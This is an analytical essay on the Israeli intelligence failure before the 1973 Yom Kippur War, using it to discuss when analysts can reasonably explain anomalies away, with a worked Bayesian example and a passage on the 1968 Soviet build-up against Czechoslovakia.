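In mid-September 1973 Israeli fighters shot down a number of Syrian aircraft. Syria then massed forces opposite the Golan Heights on a scale Israel had not seen before. Gross (2020) reports in *Declassified* that Military Intelligence believed the Syrians were making a show of force after this defeat. The Agranat Commission found that Military Intelligence also classed the deployment as defensive. Both readings were plausible, since Syria had just lost an air battle and might expect another attack.

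Twelve days before the war, King Hussein of Jordan met Meir in secret. Brookings' *Enigma* describes a continuing dispute over what he told her. The first press accounts, in 1993, claimed he had explicitly warned of a joint attack. According to Oren, Sadat and the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, kept the date from Hussein because they suspected him of talking to Israel, and his information came from a senior Syrian officer who did not know the date either. A warning without a date would have added little to the public threats Sadat had been making for years.

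Major-General Yitzhak Hofi, who commanded the northern front, received a more specific warning by telephone about a possible Syrian attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Declassified Yom Kippur war papers reveal failures* dates the call to 2 October. Hofi testified that his command asked the General Staff about the warning, that nobody there knew of it, and that an evaluation then found it was "nothing". He blamed an error in how Military Intelligence passed on information internally. If he was right, the evaluators dismissed the report partly because their own colleagues had not heard of it.

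Egypt announced a large exercise along the canal for the first week of October. It had held similar ones before, and Israeli Military Intelligence used the exercise to explain almost everything that happened there. Two divisions moved up from the Cairo area, and long convoys entered the Egyptian lines. According to The Forward's *In the Trenches, Panic and Disillusionment*, Israeli lookouts watched the Egyptians raise the sand ramparts on their bank every day and prepare dozens of places to launch rubber boats. To General Albert Mendler, who commanded the division in Sinai, this looked like preparation for war, but an army rehearsing a canal crossing would also need boats and places to launch them.

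Listening to Egyptian officers might not have shown whether an attack was coming. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*, which draws on the commission's records, reports that at least 93 per cent of Egyptian officers did not know on 4 October that a war was coming. Most of them would have talked as if they were on an exercise because they thought they were. Israel was therefore about as likely to overhear such talk before an attack as during a real exercise, which means the talk had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

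Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer at the command responsible for Sinai, argued in a memorandum on 1 October that the exercise might be cover for the final preparations for an attack. On 3 October he wrote a second memorandum, pointing to activity that did not fit an exercise. His superior, Lieutenant-Colonel David Gedalia, accepted the official estimate and left Siman-Tov's view out of the command's reports. Siman-Tov's objections therefore did not reach headquarters, where analysts could have compared his observations with those from Syria. The commission later recommended dismissing Gedalia and three other intelligence officers, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*.

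On 4 October an Israeli aircraft photographed the Egyptian side of the canal. By the next morning interpreters could see an emergency deployment larger than any before it, with the forces facing the front. The photographs showed that lookouts had not exaggerated, but they did not rule out an exercise, and Military Intelligence kept to that explanation. The Agranat Commission pointed out, however, that neither the size of the forces nor the direction they faced had any precedent.

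Soviet actions were harder to explain. During the night of 4–5 October, the Soviet Union sent transport aircraft to Cairo and Damascus to collect the families of its advisers. Soviet ships also left Port Said and Alexandria. The Israelis wondered whether the Soviets had quarrelled with Egypt and Syria or had learned that the two countries were about to attack. A quarrel was possible, since Sadat had expelled his Soviet military experts the year before. According to minutes reported by Israel National News, Zeira told the General Staff that he could not say what 11 Soviet transport planes were doing in Egypt and Syria.

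By the morning of 5 October, anyone who still believed the reassuring account had to assume that Egypt was holding an exceptionally large exercise, that Syria feared an attack, and that some breach with Moscow had affected both countries on the same night. Each was possible, and Egyptian exercises and Syrian scares had happened before. But a joint attack explained all the signs, including why they coincided.

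### The review of 5 October

That day Military Intelligence circulated a review of the two armies' alert status and activity as of 10 a.m. The review listed many warning indicators, from which an experienced reader could tell that both armies had completed their preparations. Paragraph 40 acknowledged that Egypt's emergency deployment on the canal seemed to imply an attack. But the review's best estimate was that Egypt had not changed its view of the balance of forces, and it concluded that "the probability that they intend to resume fighting is low".

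That conclusion depended entirely on the sentence about the balance of forces, which restated the Concept. The listed indicators were little help in testing that sentence, because photographs and lookouts' reports can show what an army is ready to do, but not what Sadat believed his army could achieve. The analysts needed evidence that he still held his old view and had only the estimate that he did, so they were using the Concept to support itself.

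The review also hid how divided the department was. By then, five of its six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. The review's political and military readers did not know this. They received a single estimate from the country's only source of estimates, so a minister who read that the likelihood of war was "low" could not tell whether the specialists all agreed or most of them rejected that judgement. The count of five may be somewhat too high, because analysts who look back on a disaster may remember their doubts as firmer than they were. But even if only three of the six had thought war likely, readers would have had good reason to want to know.

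Zeira told the commission that his insurance "in case the analysts are wrong" was a set of battery-powered listening devices that Israel had hidden in Egypt, the so-called special means of collection. The commander of Israel's signals intelligence had told Meir in 1972 that they would give early warning of an attack. Military Intelligence switched them on for only several hours a few days before the war and heard nothing unusual. Scholars and former officers argue that Zeira refused to use them sooner because he thought an attack unlikely and did not want to endanger the devices. He disputed this.

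The leaders regarded the devices as an insurance policy, and when Zeira reported nothing unusual from them, they took it as another reason to expect peace. But the devices were switched off, so their silence provided no information. The low estimate of the chance of war was also the reason for not risking the devices, which made the estimate less likely to be tested. The Agranat Commission was probably referring to the devices when it criticised Zeira's "exaggerated caution" in not using further measures that might have revealed important information.

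That Friday, Zeira continued to call war improbable in the prime minister's office, and he told the General Staff that the chance was "lower than low". But Israel State Archives' *From Low Probability to Yom Kippur War* (2014) records that Meir's advisers, and Zeira himself, were less sure than before. They put the regular forces on the highest alert but did not call up the reserves. In the evening Meir's office sent Washington two possible explanations of the tension. Either Egypt and Syria feared an Israeli attack, or at least one of them meant to attack Israel. The office asked Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, to tell Egypt, Syria and the Soviets that Israel had no plans to attack.

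This message made sense under both hypotheses. If the Arabs were afraid, it might calm them, and if they were planning a surprise, it would show them that Israel was watching. Kissinger's assistant, Brent Scowcroft, replied that American intelligence agreed that the deployments were defensive, though he could not understand the Soviet flights. This reply was less useful, because the Americans had based their estimate mainly on the one from Israeli Military Intelligence, and their agreement therefore added little independent confirmation.

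### The last night

At 4:45 on Friday afternoon, Military Intelligence received an intercepted message that explained the flights. Syria was expelling the Soviet experts and had told them that it and Egypt intended to go to war with Israel. Gross reports that the message did not reach the government for more than ten hours. The officer who received it told the commission that the head of his shift had said Zeira ordered them to hold it. Zeira said he did not remember doing so, but suggested he might have delayed it because it seemed to add nothing to the existing assessment and he hoped for something more significant.

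It's hard to accept that the message added nothing. That morning Zeira had not known why the planes had come, and the message gave a reason that also explained the troops on both fronts. He could reasonably have doubted its source, but the fact in doubt was very important, and if ministers had received the message at five o'clock, they would have had about eleven more hours to call up reservists.

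Marwan gave the warning that finally persuaded them. Zamir had flown to London to meet him, and at 3:50 on Saturday morning Meir's military secretary woke her to tell her what Marwan had said. The Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* is a translation of the full report. Marwan put the chance of an attack that day, "towards evening", at 99 per cent, allowing for the possibility that Sadat might change his mind. He said the Egyptians would cross the canal, seize a strip about 10 kilometres deep and then decide whether to continue. When Zamir mentioned an earlier report that a war might grow out of a large exercise, Marwan replied that this was happening.

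Parts of the report could be checked. Egyptian warships had already gone to Tobruk in Libya. On the Friday, airliners due to fly from London and Munich to Cairo had left empty for Benghazi, and the airline had told their passengers to wait. These events were far from the front, and a military exercise did not explain them.

Marwan also reported facts that an Israeli analyst might have taken as signs of peace. The new medium-range missiles were not yet operational. Twelve Egyptian fighter pilots were in the Soviet Union learning to fly the MiG-23, and Sadat had refused the air force commander's request to bring them home. Under the Concept, these facts meant that Egypt was not ready. Sadat had decided to attack anyway. Marwan agreed that starting a war then made no sense, but he insisted that the decision was not a political trick.

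Grabo writes that the only totally reliable indication of an attack is immediate access to the enemy's decision or to the order to carry it out. Marwan came close to providing that, which is why one conversation with him could persuade Israel's leaders that war was imminent when a week of troop movements had not. Shlomo Gazit, who succeeded Zeira, later said that the leadership had depended on Marwan and had not judged war imminent until he said so. This dependence was dangerous because a spy can be ill, under suspicion or out of the country, and Marwan gave barely ten hours' notice.

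Even this warning lost some of its value, because Military Intelligence told the army to expect the attack at six in the evening and it began at two in the afternoon. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* describes how Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, then disagreed about how many reservists to call up. Meir sided with Elazar, who wanted more. But she rejected his proposal for a pre-emptive air strike, because she expected to need American help and did not want Israel to appear to have started the war. The sirens sounded while ministers were still discussing what to do if Egypt attacked alone.

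### The question about Sadat's aim

Grabo's five questions, which she applies to Egypt in the years before the war, help locate the mistake. Three of the answers were plainly yes. Sadat was committed to recovering the territory lost in 1967, force could at least contribute to that, and diplomacy offered him little hope. Marwan confirmed the point about diplomacy in London when he said nobody in Cairo expected anything from political contacts. The other two questions were whether Egypt had the forces to succeed and could tolerate the risk. The Israelis answered no to both, and by Grabo's rule two negative answers make an attack much less probable.

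Grabo considers the Israelis largely right about the military balance. Egypt could not defeat Israel, and she thinks Egypt escaped disaster only because the superpowers intervened. The Israelis were wrong to believe that the Egyptians could not even cross the canal, but their larger mistake was to misunderstand the purpose of the attack. Sadat calculated that it would bring the political result he wanted even if it failed militarily. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017) explains that he expected the superpowers to step in and force both sides to negotiate if Egypt took some ground by surprise and held it for a few days.

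This changes the answers to both questions. Egypt's army was too weak to reconquer Sinai but strong enough to take 10 kilometres of it, within range of its own anti-aircraft missiles. The risk was also more tolerable, because Sadat could lose many of the later battles and still achieve his aim. The Israeli analysts had asked whether Egypt could win the war that Israel would have wanted to win in Egypt's place. The five questions do not prevent this error, because each is asked about a given objective. An analyst has to ask them again for every objective the adversary might plausibly have.

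Israel's leaders knew that Egypt had a reason to want a limited first step and a plan for one, but they did not think the Arabs were serious about going to war. In December 1972 Elazar had said that the Egyptians feared the stalemate would continue without fighting, and Meir thought Sadat might open fire to break it. But they expected this political motive to lead only to small operations, such as shelling or helicopter raids, and thought Egypt would cross the canal only in a full-scale war, which it could not win. Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence* states that by mid-1973 Israeli analysts also knew the Egyptian war plan, including a first advance of about ten kilometres.

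### Explanations of the failure

The Agranat Commission gave three reasons for the failure: Military Intelligence's "obdurate adherence" to the Concept, Zeira's unfounded promise of warning, and the misreading of the reports that arrived in the last days. It blamed Zeira and his head of research most, but also recommended Elazar's removal. It found that Dayan had acted reasonably on the advice he received. The Commission's diagnosis fits the review of 5 October well, but it does not explain why five of the six senior analysts, who had worked with the Concept for as long as anyone, had given it up by then.

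Part of the explanation is how Israel organised its intelligence, which Shlaim (1976) emphasises in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*. The country had one estimating body, which belonged to a military hierarchy, and nobody outside was in a position to challenge its estimates. The commission also criticised this monopoly. Intelligence officers in the navy and at the northern command had concluded from the activity they followed that Egypt and Syria were preparing for war, but their assessments did not reach the leadership. With a second estimating body, Meir might at least have learned that competent people disagreed.

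The Israeli political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph puts more weight on individuals, above all Zeira. He and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski argue that Zeira had a strong need for cognitive closure, a desire to settle on a firm answer. Zeira's predecessor, Aharon Yariv, was more willing to hear conflicting assessments. According to Brookings, Yariv had also believed before the 1967 war that Egypt would not fight, because much of its army was in Yemen, but he changed his mind a few days before the war began. This comparison supports Bar-Joseph only weakly, because Yariv faced different evidence. Israeli intelligence had also failed to warn of an Egyptian deployment near the border in 1960, under another director, again because it misjudged Egypt's intentions.

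The institutional and personal explanations are most convincing together. Zeira could hold back a message for ten hours, and issue an estimate that most of his specialists doubted, because no other agency would publish a different estimate. A more open director of the same organisation might have circulated the disagreement. The Concept better explains how signs were dismissed in the weeks before October, when there were fewer of them and most analysts still expected peace.

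Oren objects that the commission turned a set of working assumptions into a dogma, and that it had reasons to do so. Its terms of reference suited Meir, it spared the politicians, and one of its members had sounded out Meir's confidants about a cabinet post hours before agreeing to serve. In Oren's account, the analysts debated the evidence, including whether Scud missiles had reached Egypt and who controlled them. They decided that the missiles were probably not yet available. Oren considers that an error, though Marwan's report that the new missiles were not operational gives their conclusion some support.

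He is right that the commission's wording makes the analysts' thinking look neater than it was. Paragraph 40 of the review mentions only Egypt's estimate of the balance of forces, not airfields or missiles. But that makes the analysts' position worse, because analysts who assume Egypt is waiting for particular weapons at least know what to look for. They could check an assumption that Sadat still felt too weak only by watching what his army did, and they had already explained that away.

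Oren's stronger argument is about the decision not to mobilise. About 36 hours before the attack, he writes, Israel's leaders stopped relying on the estimate of low probability and acted on the suspicion that war might come. They still did not call up the reserves because they trusted the regular army to stop an attack without them. He calls this belief the real concept. Kipnis (2023) goes further and argues that the war did not surprise the leaders, and that their political conduct mattered more than the intelligence failure. Shalom (2024) observes that discussion of the preconception usually stresses its military side.

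Kipnis overstates the case. When the sirens sounded, Meir said, "So they did surprise us, after all", and several ministers had learned of the danger only at that meeting. But there is good evidence for the belief Oren describes. BESA Center's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) quotes the air force commander, Motti Hod, promising Elazar in April 1973 that his aircraft could hold off any Egyptian bridgehead for 24 hours and make up for the shortage of tanks in Sinai. Egypt had by then packed the canal front with anti-aircraft missiles. In the same article, Gershon Hacohen, a retired Israeli general, argues that earlier mobilisation would have helped against Syria but perhaps not against Egypt, whose infantry carried large numbers of anti-tank missiles that the Israeli army had not prepared for.

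The two beliefs supported each other. If the leaders had doubted that one division could hold the canal, even a small chance of war would have been a reason to call up some reservists. If they had thought war likely, they would have had reason to ask how the division would manage alone. The Agranat Commission found that the army had no properly detailed plan for that case because it relied so completely on Zeira's promise. The commission thought Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week and an extensive one by Friday morning, even without knowing what Egypt and Syria intended.

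## When it is reasonable to explain an anomaly away

Most of the reasons Israeli analysts gave for the build-up in 1973 were plausible, and similar reasons had been correct in earlier years. Armies hold exercises far more often than they attack, so a rule against innocent explanations would not have helped the analysts. They needed a way to tell whether an innocent explanation was sound or merely comforting.

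To explain an anomaly away is to attribute it to an innocent cause, so that it no longer counts towards a warning. This reasoning is often good, although the phrase is usually a criticism. The computer scientist Judea Pearl described it in 1988, in a passage that *Unifying Computing and Cognition* quotes. When either of two causes could produce an observation, evidence for one makes the other less credible. In Pearl's example, somebody calls you at the office to say that your burglar alarm has gone off, and you rush home. If you then hear on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off alarms, you have less reason to fear a burglar.

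### Ignoring, doubting and waiting

An analyst can also set an anomaly aside without explaining it. Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, classified how scientists and students respond to results that contradict their beliefs, and one of their cases shows both responses. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues reported an unusually large amount of the metal iridium in rock from the time of the last great extinction. They argued that a meteor or comet had brought the iridium and caused the extinction. The palaeontologists at a later conference on mass extinctions ignored the anomaly and never mentioned iridium, although Alvarez was there. Other scientists tried to explain it away by accepting the measurement but suggesting that the iridium had seeped down from the limestone above.

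Someone who said Alvarez's instruments were faulty would have been doubting the source. Another response is to suspend judgement, as astronomers in the late nineteenth century did with Mercury's orbit. They knew it did not quite fit Newton's mechanics, but they left the problem open, believing that someone would eventually solve it within Newton's theory.

All of these responses occurred before the attacks of 1941 and 1973. Outerbridge doubted that *Condor* had seen a submarine at all. The officer who interpreted the radar blip at Opana accepted that aircraft were approaching but explained them away as B-17s. Zeira suspended judgement, at least briefly, when he told the General Staff that he could not say what the Soviet transport planes were doing.

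An analyst can doubt that a reported anomaly happened, explain it as innocent, or suspend judgement, and each response needs a different follow-up. A second source can settle whether the event happened, but it can't test an innocent explanation, because an analyst who offers one already accepts that the event happened. To test the explanation, the analyst has to look for other effects of the supposed cause. If the analyst suspends judgement, somebody has to return to the question later.

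Doubt is also easy to apply selectively. In an experiment by Gorman that Chinn and Brewer describe, people trying to discover a rule learned that any result contradicting their hypothesis had a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. They often rejected such results, apparently assuming they were among the wrong ones. An analyst who knows that one report in five is unreliable can make the same mistake by assuming that the unreliable ones are all among the alarming reports.

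### Why innocent explanations are usually right

Wars are much rarer than events that look like preparation for war, so an analyst who explains an anomaly away will usually be right. Grabo estimated that things are normal about 95 per cent of the time. Chinn and Brewer quote a similar figure for science from the physicist Richard Muller, who thought that a scientist who dismissed every claim of a great discovery out of hand would be right 95 per cent of the time. They also quote the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who observed that there are always some discrepancies between theory and data, and that ordinary scientific work usually resolves even the most stubborn ones eventually.

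A theory with a good record also deserves some patience. As *Anomaly, Paradox and Progress* summarises their proposals, Laudan, Laudan and Donovan suggested that scientists ignore an anomaly as long as the theory keeps correctly predicting new phenomena. An intelligence office would soon have no estimate to offer if it abandoned its standing one after every odd report.

This argument is limited because, if 5 claims in 100 are real discoveries, as in Muller's figure, a scientist who dismisses every claim is right 95 times but misses all five discoveries. Warning analysts are there to catch the rare real cases, so the percentage of their dismissals that are correct is a poor measure of their work.

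A better argument for innocent explanations is that a single cause can produce many anomalies. A large military exercise can move tanks, fill the roads with convoys, increase radio traffic, cancel leave and bring bridging equipment to a river. An analyst who counts each as separate evidence of war may become almost certain of an attack because of a single exercise.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack in the coming month at 2 per cent, or odds of 1 to 49. The five anomalies just listed then appear, each three times as probable if an attack is coming as if it is not. If the analyst treats them as independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to 3⁵, or 243. The odds rise to 243 to 49, a probability of about 83 per cent.

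But suppose this country holds a large exercise in 30 per cent of the months when no attack is coming, and that an exercise, like an attack, would produce all five anomalies 80 per cent of the time. Without either, the five would almost never appear together. The probability of seeing them without an attack is therefore 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. The likelihood ratio for the whole group is 0.8 ÷ 0.24, or about 3.3, hardly more than the analyst had been giving each anomaly alone. The odds of an attack are now 3.3 to 49, a probability of about 6 per cent.

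The sixth anomaly is that the country's main ally flies its advisers' families home overnight. The ally would have no reason to do this for an exercise, and the analyst judges it 20 times as probable before an attack as during an exercise. The odds of an attack rise to about 67 to 49, a probability of about 58 per cent.

| Evidence, and how the analyst treats it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack |
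|---|---|---|
| No anomalies yet | – | 2% |
| Five anomalies, treated as independent | 243 | 83% |
| Five anomalies, which one exercise could produce | 3.3 | 6% |
| The same five, plus one that the exercise does not predict | 3.3 × 20 | 58% |

It is reasonable to explain an anomaly away only if the explanation predicts that anomaly. The analyst was right to attribute the tanks and convoys to the exercise. Attributing the evacuation to the exercise as well, just because one was already under way, would leave the estimate at 6 per cent and disregard the most informative of the six observations.

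Grabo suggests looking for things that an army rarely or never does in peacetime, because real preparations include them and exercises do not. For example, if the law lets the army recall reservists for no more than three months in peacetime, evidence that it is keeping them longer could mean that the government has secretly issued wartime decrees. She also expects preparations for a large and risky war to disrupt many areas of national life. An exercise should mostly affect the armed forces, so anomalies in diplomacy or civilian transport are harder to explain as part of one.

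The result also depends on how common the innocent cause is. If the country held such an exercise in only 3 per cent of quiet months, the first five anomalies alone would raise the chance of attack to about 40 per cent. Analysts who explain a build-up as an exercise should therefore find out how often the army has held one of that size. According to the Agranat Commission, Egypt had never held an exercise as large as its 1973 build-up.

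### When confirming the exercise does not help

An analyst might expect that proof of the exercise would settle the matter. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) gives the exact condition under which learning of one cause lowers belief in another. It applies to two possible causes, A and B, that are independent of each other before anyone makes the observation. Once somebody has observed their possible effect, learning that A is present makes B less probable if

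P(effect | both) × P(effect | neither) < P(effect | A only) × P(effect | B only)

where each P is the probability of the effect given the causes named. For the five anomalies, the left side is close to zero, because they almost never appear together when there is neither an exercise nor an attack. The right side is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The condition holds, and an exercise explains the anomalies away.

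If the left side is larger, learning of the exercise makes an attack *more* probable. This can happen when an effect usually needs both causes. Suppose an army fails to release its reservists on the due date. It would have few reservists to keep unless it had been holding an exercise, and little reason to keep them unless it planned an attack. If the probability of the army keeping them is 50 per cent with both causes, 5 per cent with either one alone and 1 per cent with neither, the left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0025, so news of the exercise should increase the analyst's concern.

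It matters even more in warning that the causes are independent, because an army that plans to attack can announce an exercise, whereas a burglar can't arrange an earthquake. If exercises were equally common whether or not an attack was coming, confirming one in the worked example would bring the chance of attack back down to about 2 per cent. If every attacker used an exercise as cover, confirming one would leave the chance at about 6 per cent, because an exercise would be more probable before an attack. The Egyptian attack grew out of a large exercise, so proof that the exercise was taking place should have done little to reassure the Israelis.

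### Signs of a bad explanation

An analyst who explains each anomaly separately should multiply the probabilities of the explanations. In a given month, there might be a 30 per cent chance of an exercise, a 10 per cent chance of a border scare, a 5 per cent chance of a quarrel with an ally and a 2 per cent chance of an attack. Each of the first three is more likely than an attack, but if they are unrelated, the chance of all three in the same month is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.15 per cent. An attack that would produce all the same signs is about 13 times as likely as this coincidence. A link between any of the three causes would make the coincidence more likely. Israeli analysts faced a similar comparison on 5 October 1973, although nobody knows the true figures.

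People often fail to make this comparison because they deal with anomalies one at a time. In an experiment by Wisniewski and Medin, which Chinn and Brewer describe, students guessed whether city or farm children had made certain drawings. One student attributed a drawing that showed a television character to a city child, reasoning that city children watch more television. On learning that a farm child had drawn it, the student decided that the character came from the child's imagination. The student kept the rule, and could have used the same kind of excuse to protect it from any number of wrong guesses.

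A good explanation also predicts something besides the fact that prompted it. In the 1840s astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet should be, looked there and found Neptune. Some later explained Mercury's orbit in the same way. They were wrong, but their explanation could also be tested by searching for the planet. No one found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually accounted for the orbit without it.

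Some explanations of this kind are easier to test than others. In a study by Jean Piaget, also in Chinn and Brewer's review, young children expected a balance with one weight in each pan to tip like a seesaw. When it stayed level, one six-year-old decided that the weights were too light. This was wrong, but anyone could have tested it with heavier weights. One of Galileo's opponents gave an explanation that was much harder to test. He accepted that the telescope showed mountains on the moon, but proposed that they lay inside a completely transparent crystal sphere, so the moon was still perfectly round.

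Vague explanations are also hard to test. Chinn and Brewer report a study of chemistry undergraduates whose correct laboratory results contradicted what they believed. Of these students, 45 per cent blamed an experimental error, but almost half of them could not name a specific one. "It must be some kind of drill" is similarly vague. "It is the annual river-crossing exercise, which ends on Sunday" is much better, because the analyst can check on Monday whether the troops have left.

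The worst explanations are compatible with anything that might happen. RIEAS, a research institute in Athens, argues that Israel before the 1973 war never considered what would require it to reconsider its hypothesis. This is a little unfair, since under the Concept, Egypt was waiting for particular weapons. But their arrival would have been consistent with the Concept and would only have meant that the expected war was closer. Apart from direct evidence about Sadat's reasoning, only an attack without those weapons could have proved the Concept wrong.

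Some of Grabo's colleagues reasoned more crudely. They accepted that she had all the indications but said they "just do not believe he'll do that". In the mid-1950s, a very intelligent supervisor of political intelligence on the Soviet Union resisted the judgement that Moscow was preparing to sell arms to the Middle East for weeks. The supervisor reasoned that Moscow had never exported arms outside the communist world and therefore never would. Anyone who reasons this way will reject evidence of anything that hasn't happened before.

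### Looking for evidence against the explanation

Isaac Ben-Israel, an Israeli intelligence analyst with a master's degree in the philosophy of science (*Ben-Israel Isaac, Cohn Institute*, Tel Aviv University), proposed that analysts should look for evidence that would refute their estimates. His 1989 article on the logic of intelligence estimates drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that no number of observations can prove a general theory, but one can refute it.

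Analysts usually work by induction, gathering reports and adopting the conclusion that most of them seem to support. On Popper's approach, they would treat the estimate as a guess and deduce what must or cannot happen if it is right. They would then ask collectors to look for evidence that would prove it wrong, and give the estimate up if they found it. Ben-Israel applied this method to the information Israel had before the 1973 war. A note in Grabo's book describes the exercise as hypothetical but convincing, and adds that analysts can use the method only if they have enough time to influence what collectors look for.

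In the worked example, more reports of tanks and convoys would fit an exercise, but they would also fit an attack, so they would not help the analyst decide between the two. Using this method, the analyst would instead send someone to look for things an exercise would not include. In 1973, for example, Israel had information that Egyptian soldiers had been allowed to break the Ramadan fast, which an army would have had less reason to allow during a routine exercise.

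Observations rarely refute an explanation strictly. Chinn and Brewer note that several philosophers have argued that data can never logically force anyone to give up a particular hypothesis, because the fault may lie in another belief the test relied on. An analyst who learns that troops have received live ammunition can still suppose that the report is wrong or that this year's exercise includes live firing. In practice, analysts can only look for observations that are much more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. Popper's advice and Bayes' theorem then have much the same implication, since both favour looking for a sixth anomaly that would help distinguish the hypotheses over collecting more anomalies like the first five.

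A test can eliminate only explanations that somebody has thought of. *Big Data and Strategic Intelligence* (2015), which also starts from Popper, therefore recommends using large data sets to suggest hypotheses as well as to find facts that refute them. Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, argues for abductive reasoning, in which an analyst starts from a surprising fact and looks for an explanation that would make it unsurprising. On the morning of 5 October, an analyst looking at the Soviet flights could have asked what Moscow might have learned that would make it remove its advisers' families in such a hurry.

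Grabo's less formal rule is that an analyst should keep an anomaly until it proves erroneous or has a "really satisfactory" other explanation, and should not accept an explanation just because it is the most reassuring one available. She doesn't define "satisfactory", but the worked example suggests that the innocent cause should at least be reasonably common and be expected to produce the anomaly.

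Keeping the reports after they seem to be explained also lets the analyst correct a mistaken explanation. If the analyst learns that there was no exercise, the five anomalies no longer have an innocent cause, and the estimate should rise from 6 per cent back towards 83 per cent unless the analyst finds another common cause.

### Objections to testing and suspicion

Refuting an explanation takes time that warning analysts often don't have. Grabo writes that they usually cannot delay a judgement until they have all the evidence, and that people with long academic training may find this hard to accept. Waiting to see whether the Egyptian troops went home after their exercise would have been a fair test, but the attack came before the week ended.

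Some tests never produce a result. *Accuracy of Intel Estimates*, a CIA article, observes that nobody can check a great many of the judgements in American national intelligence estimates because the facts are not available. If analysts estimate that a political leader is in serious trouble and nothing much comes of it, they may never learn whether they were wrong. Grabo writes that in warning intelligence, some reports remain impossible to classify as relevant or irrelevant even after the crisis is over.

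Analysts can also reject a good idea too early. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn cite Tweney's argument that the physicist Michael Faraday did well by first looking for evidence that confirmed a hypothesis and trying to disconfirm it only later. A new hypothesis usually has gaps, and one mistaken observation can make people drop it. In warning, the new hypothesis is often that an attack is coming, while the reassuring hypothesis has had years of support. Faraday's practice would then favour testing the reassuring hypothesis hard at once and giving the alarming one some time to develop. But an analyst who did this for every alarming idea would soon have too many to follow.

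The most common complaint about Grabo's approach is that habitual suspicion produces false alarms. In the worked example, all five anomalies appear before 80 per cent of attacks and in 24 per cent of quiet months, but 98 of every 100 months are quiet. An office that raised the alarm whenever it saw all five would give about 15 false alarms for every correct one.

Grabo replies that no responsible warning analyst takes the worst view of every rumour, and that a single report is rarely a reason to alert anyone. She adds that experienced analysts have often calmed others in tense periods because they knew the facts better. She offers no count of such cases and was defending her own profession, but her distinction between keeping an anomaly on file and raising an alarm still answers the complaint well. An analyst whose estimate has reached 6 per cent can keep all five reports and ask for more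 information without alerting the prime minister.

Suspicion can also become impossible to refute. Grabo tells analysts to presume that an adversary will try to surprise them. An analyst who takes this too far can treat a quiet border as concealment and an announced exercise as cover, so that nothing would count against an attack. Analysts who suspect an attack should therefore decide what evidence would reduce their suspicion. One example is the return of bridging equipment to its depots, because an army about to cross a river could not easily do without it.

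## Evidence that is rare, missing or planted

When good evidence conflicts, analysts have to decide how much weight to give each item. The number of reports on each side is a poor guide, because one report of something armies do only before a war may matter more than ten reports of things they do every month. The adversary may also have planted some of the reports.

### How often it happens without a war

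Grabo asks how rare an alarming preparation is, how often it has happened in peacetime, including in crises that ended without fighting, and how likely it would be if no war were coming. These questions all concern the chance of seeing the preparation when no attack is coming. The likelihood ratio also depends on the chance of seeing it when an attack is coming. For example, the sudden death of a defence minister is rare in peacetime, but it is just as rare before an attack, so it gives no warning.

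Some of the preparations that Grabo considers nearly unique to war are large, such as full national mobilisation or the release of nuclear weapons to field commanders. Others are small and easy to miss, such as sending interpreters and prisoner-interrogation teams to front-line units, or storing rails and sleepers beside railways to repair bombed track. She warns that analysts tend to overlook these small preparations in a large build-up because troop movements look more impressive on a map. Yet they may be what distinguishes the build-up from an exercise.

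She therefore rejects the saying that "all indicators are ambiguous". She accepts that almost every indication leaves some doubt, since leaders can call off an attack at the last minute. But she objects to treating all doubts as equal, which makes a release of nuclear weapons seem no more informative than a hostile newspaper campaign.

Grabo is right about that, but one of her examples is weaker than she suggests. She lists full combat readiness in all forces among the steps that distinguish war from peace. In *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (1972), she writes that Soviet forces apparently reached their highest readiness on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, and no war followed. Khrushchev later said he had received information that morning that the Americans would attack Cuba within two or three days. Full readiness is strong evidence that a government expects fighting,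 but it doesn't show who will start it.

Grabo distinguishes a country preparing to attack from one that fears attack by comparing the ground forces in an area with what its defence would need. A country that strengthens only its air defences and shelters probably fears attack, but one that also masses more troops than defence could require probably expects retaliation for its own attack.

The weight an unprecedented step deserves also depends on how long collectors have been watching. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* months, its chance in any one month is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. If collectors have watched an army for 20 years without seeing a certain step, its monthly chance is probably below 3 ÷ 240, or 1.25 per cent. If the step comes before half of all attacks, its likelihood ratio is then probably at least 40. After only three years of watching, that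 minimum falls to 6. These ratios are too high if most of the months were calm, because armies do unusual things more often in a crisis.

### The build-up against Czechoslovakia

In January 1968 the Czechoslovak communist leadership began a programme of dramatic liberalisation, according to the CIA's *Strategic Warning and the Role of Intelligence*, and Moscow grew increasingly worried. Some Soviet units had mobilised and moved to the border by early May, but the main mobilisation and deployment came after mid-July. At about midnight on 20 August, 15 or 16 Soviet divisions invaded with three Polish divisions and smaller allied contingents, according to *From Spring Part Two*, a history of the work of the National Security Agency (the American signals intelligence service).

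The preparations in May were real, but they were also consistent with an attempt to frighten the government in Prague, and an analyst who took them as a sign of imminent invasion would have been wrong for more than three months. By August the build-up was much harder to explain as pressure. Grabo describes it as the largest concentration of Soviet combat power since the Second World War, considerably larger than the force that crushed the Hungarian revolt in 1956.

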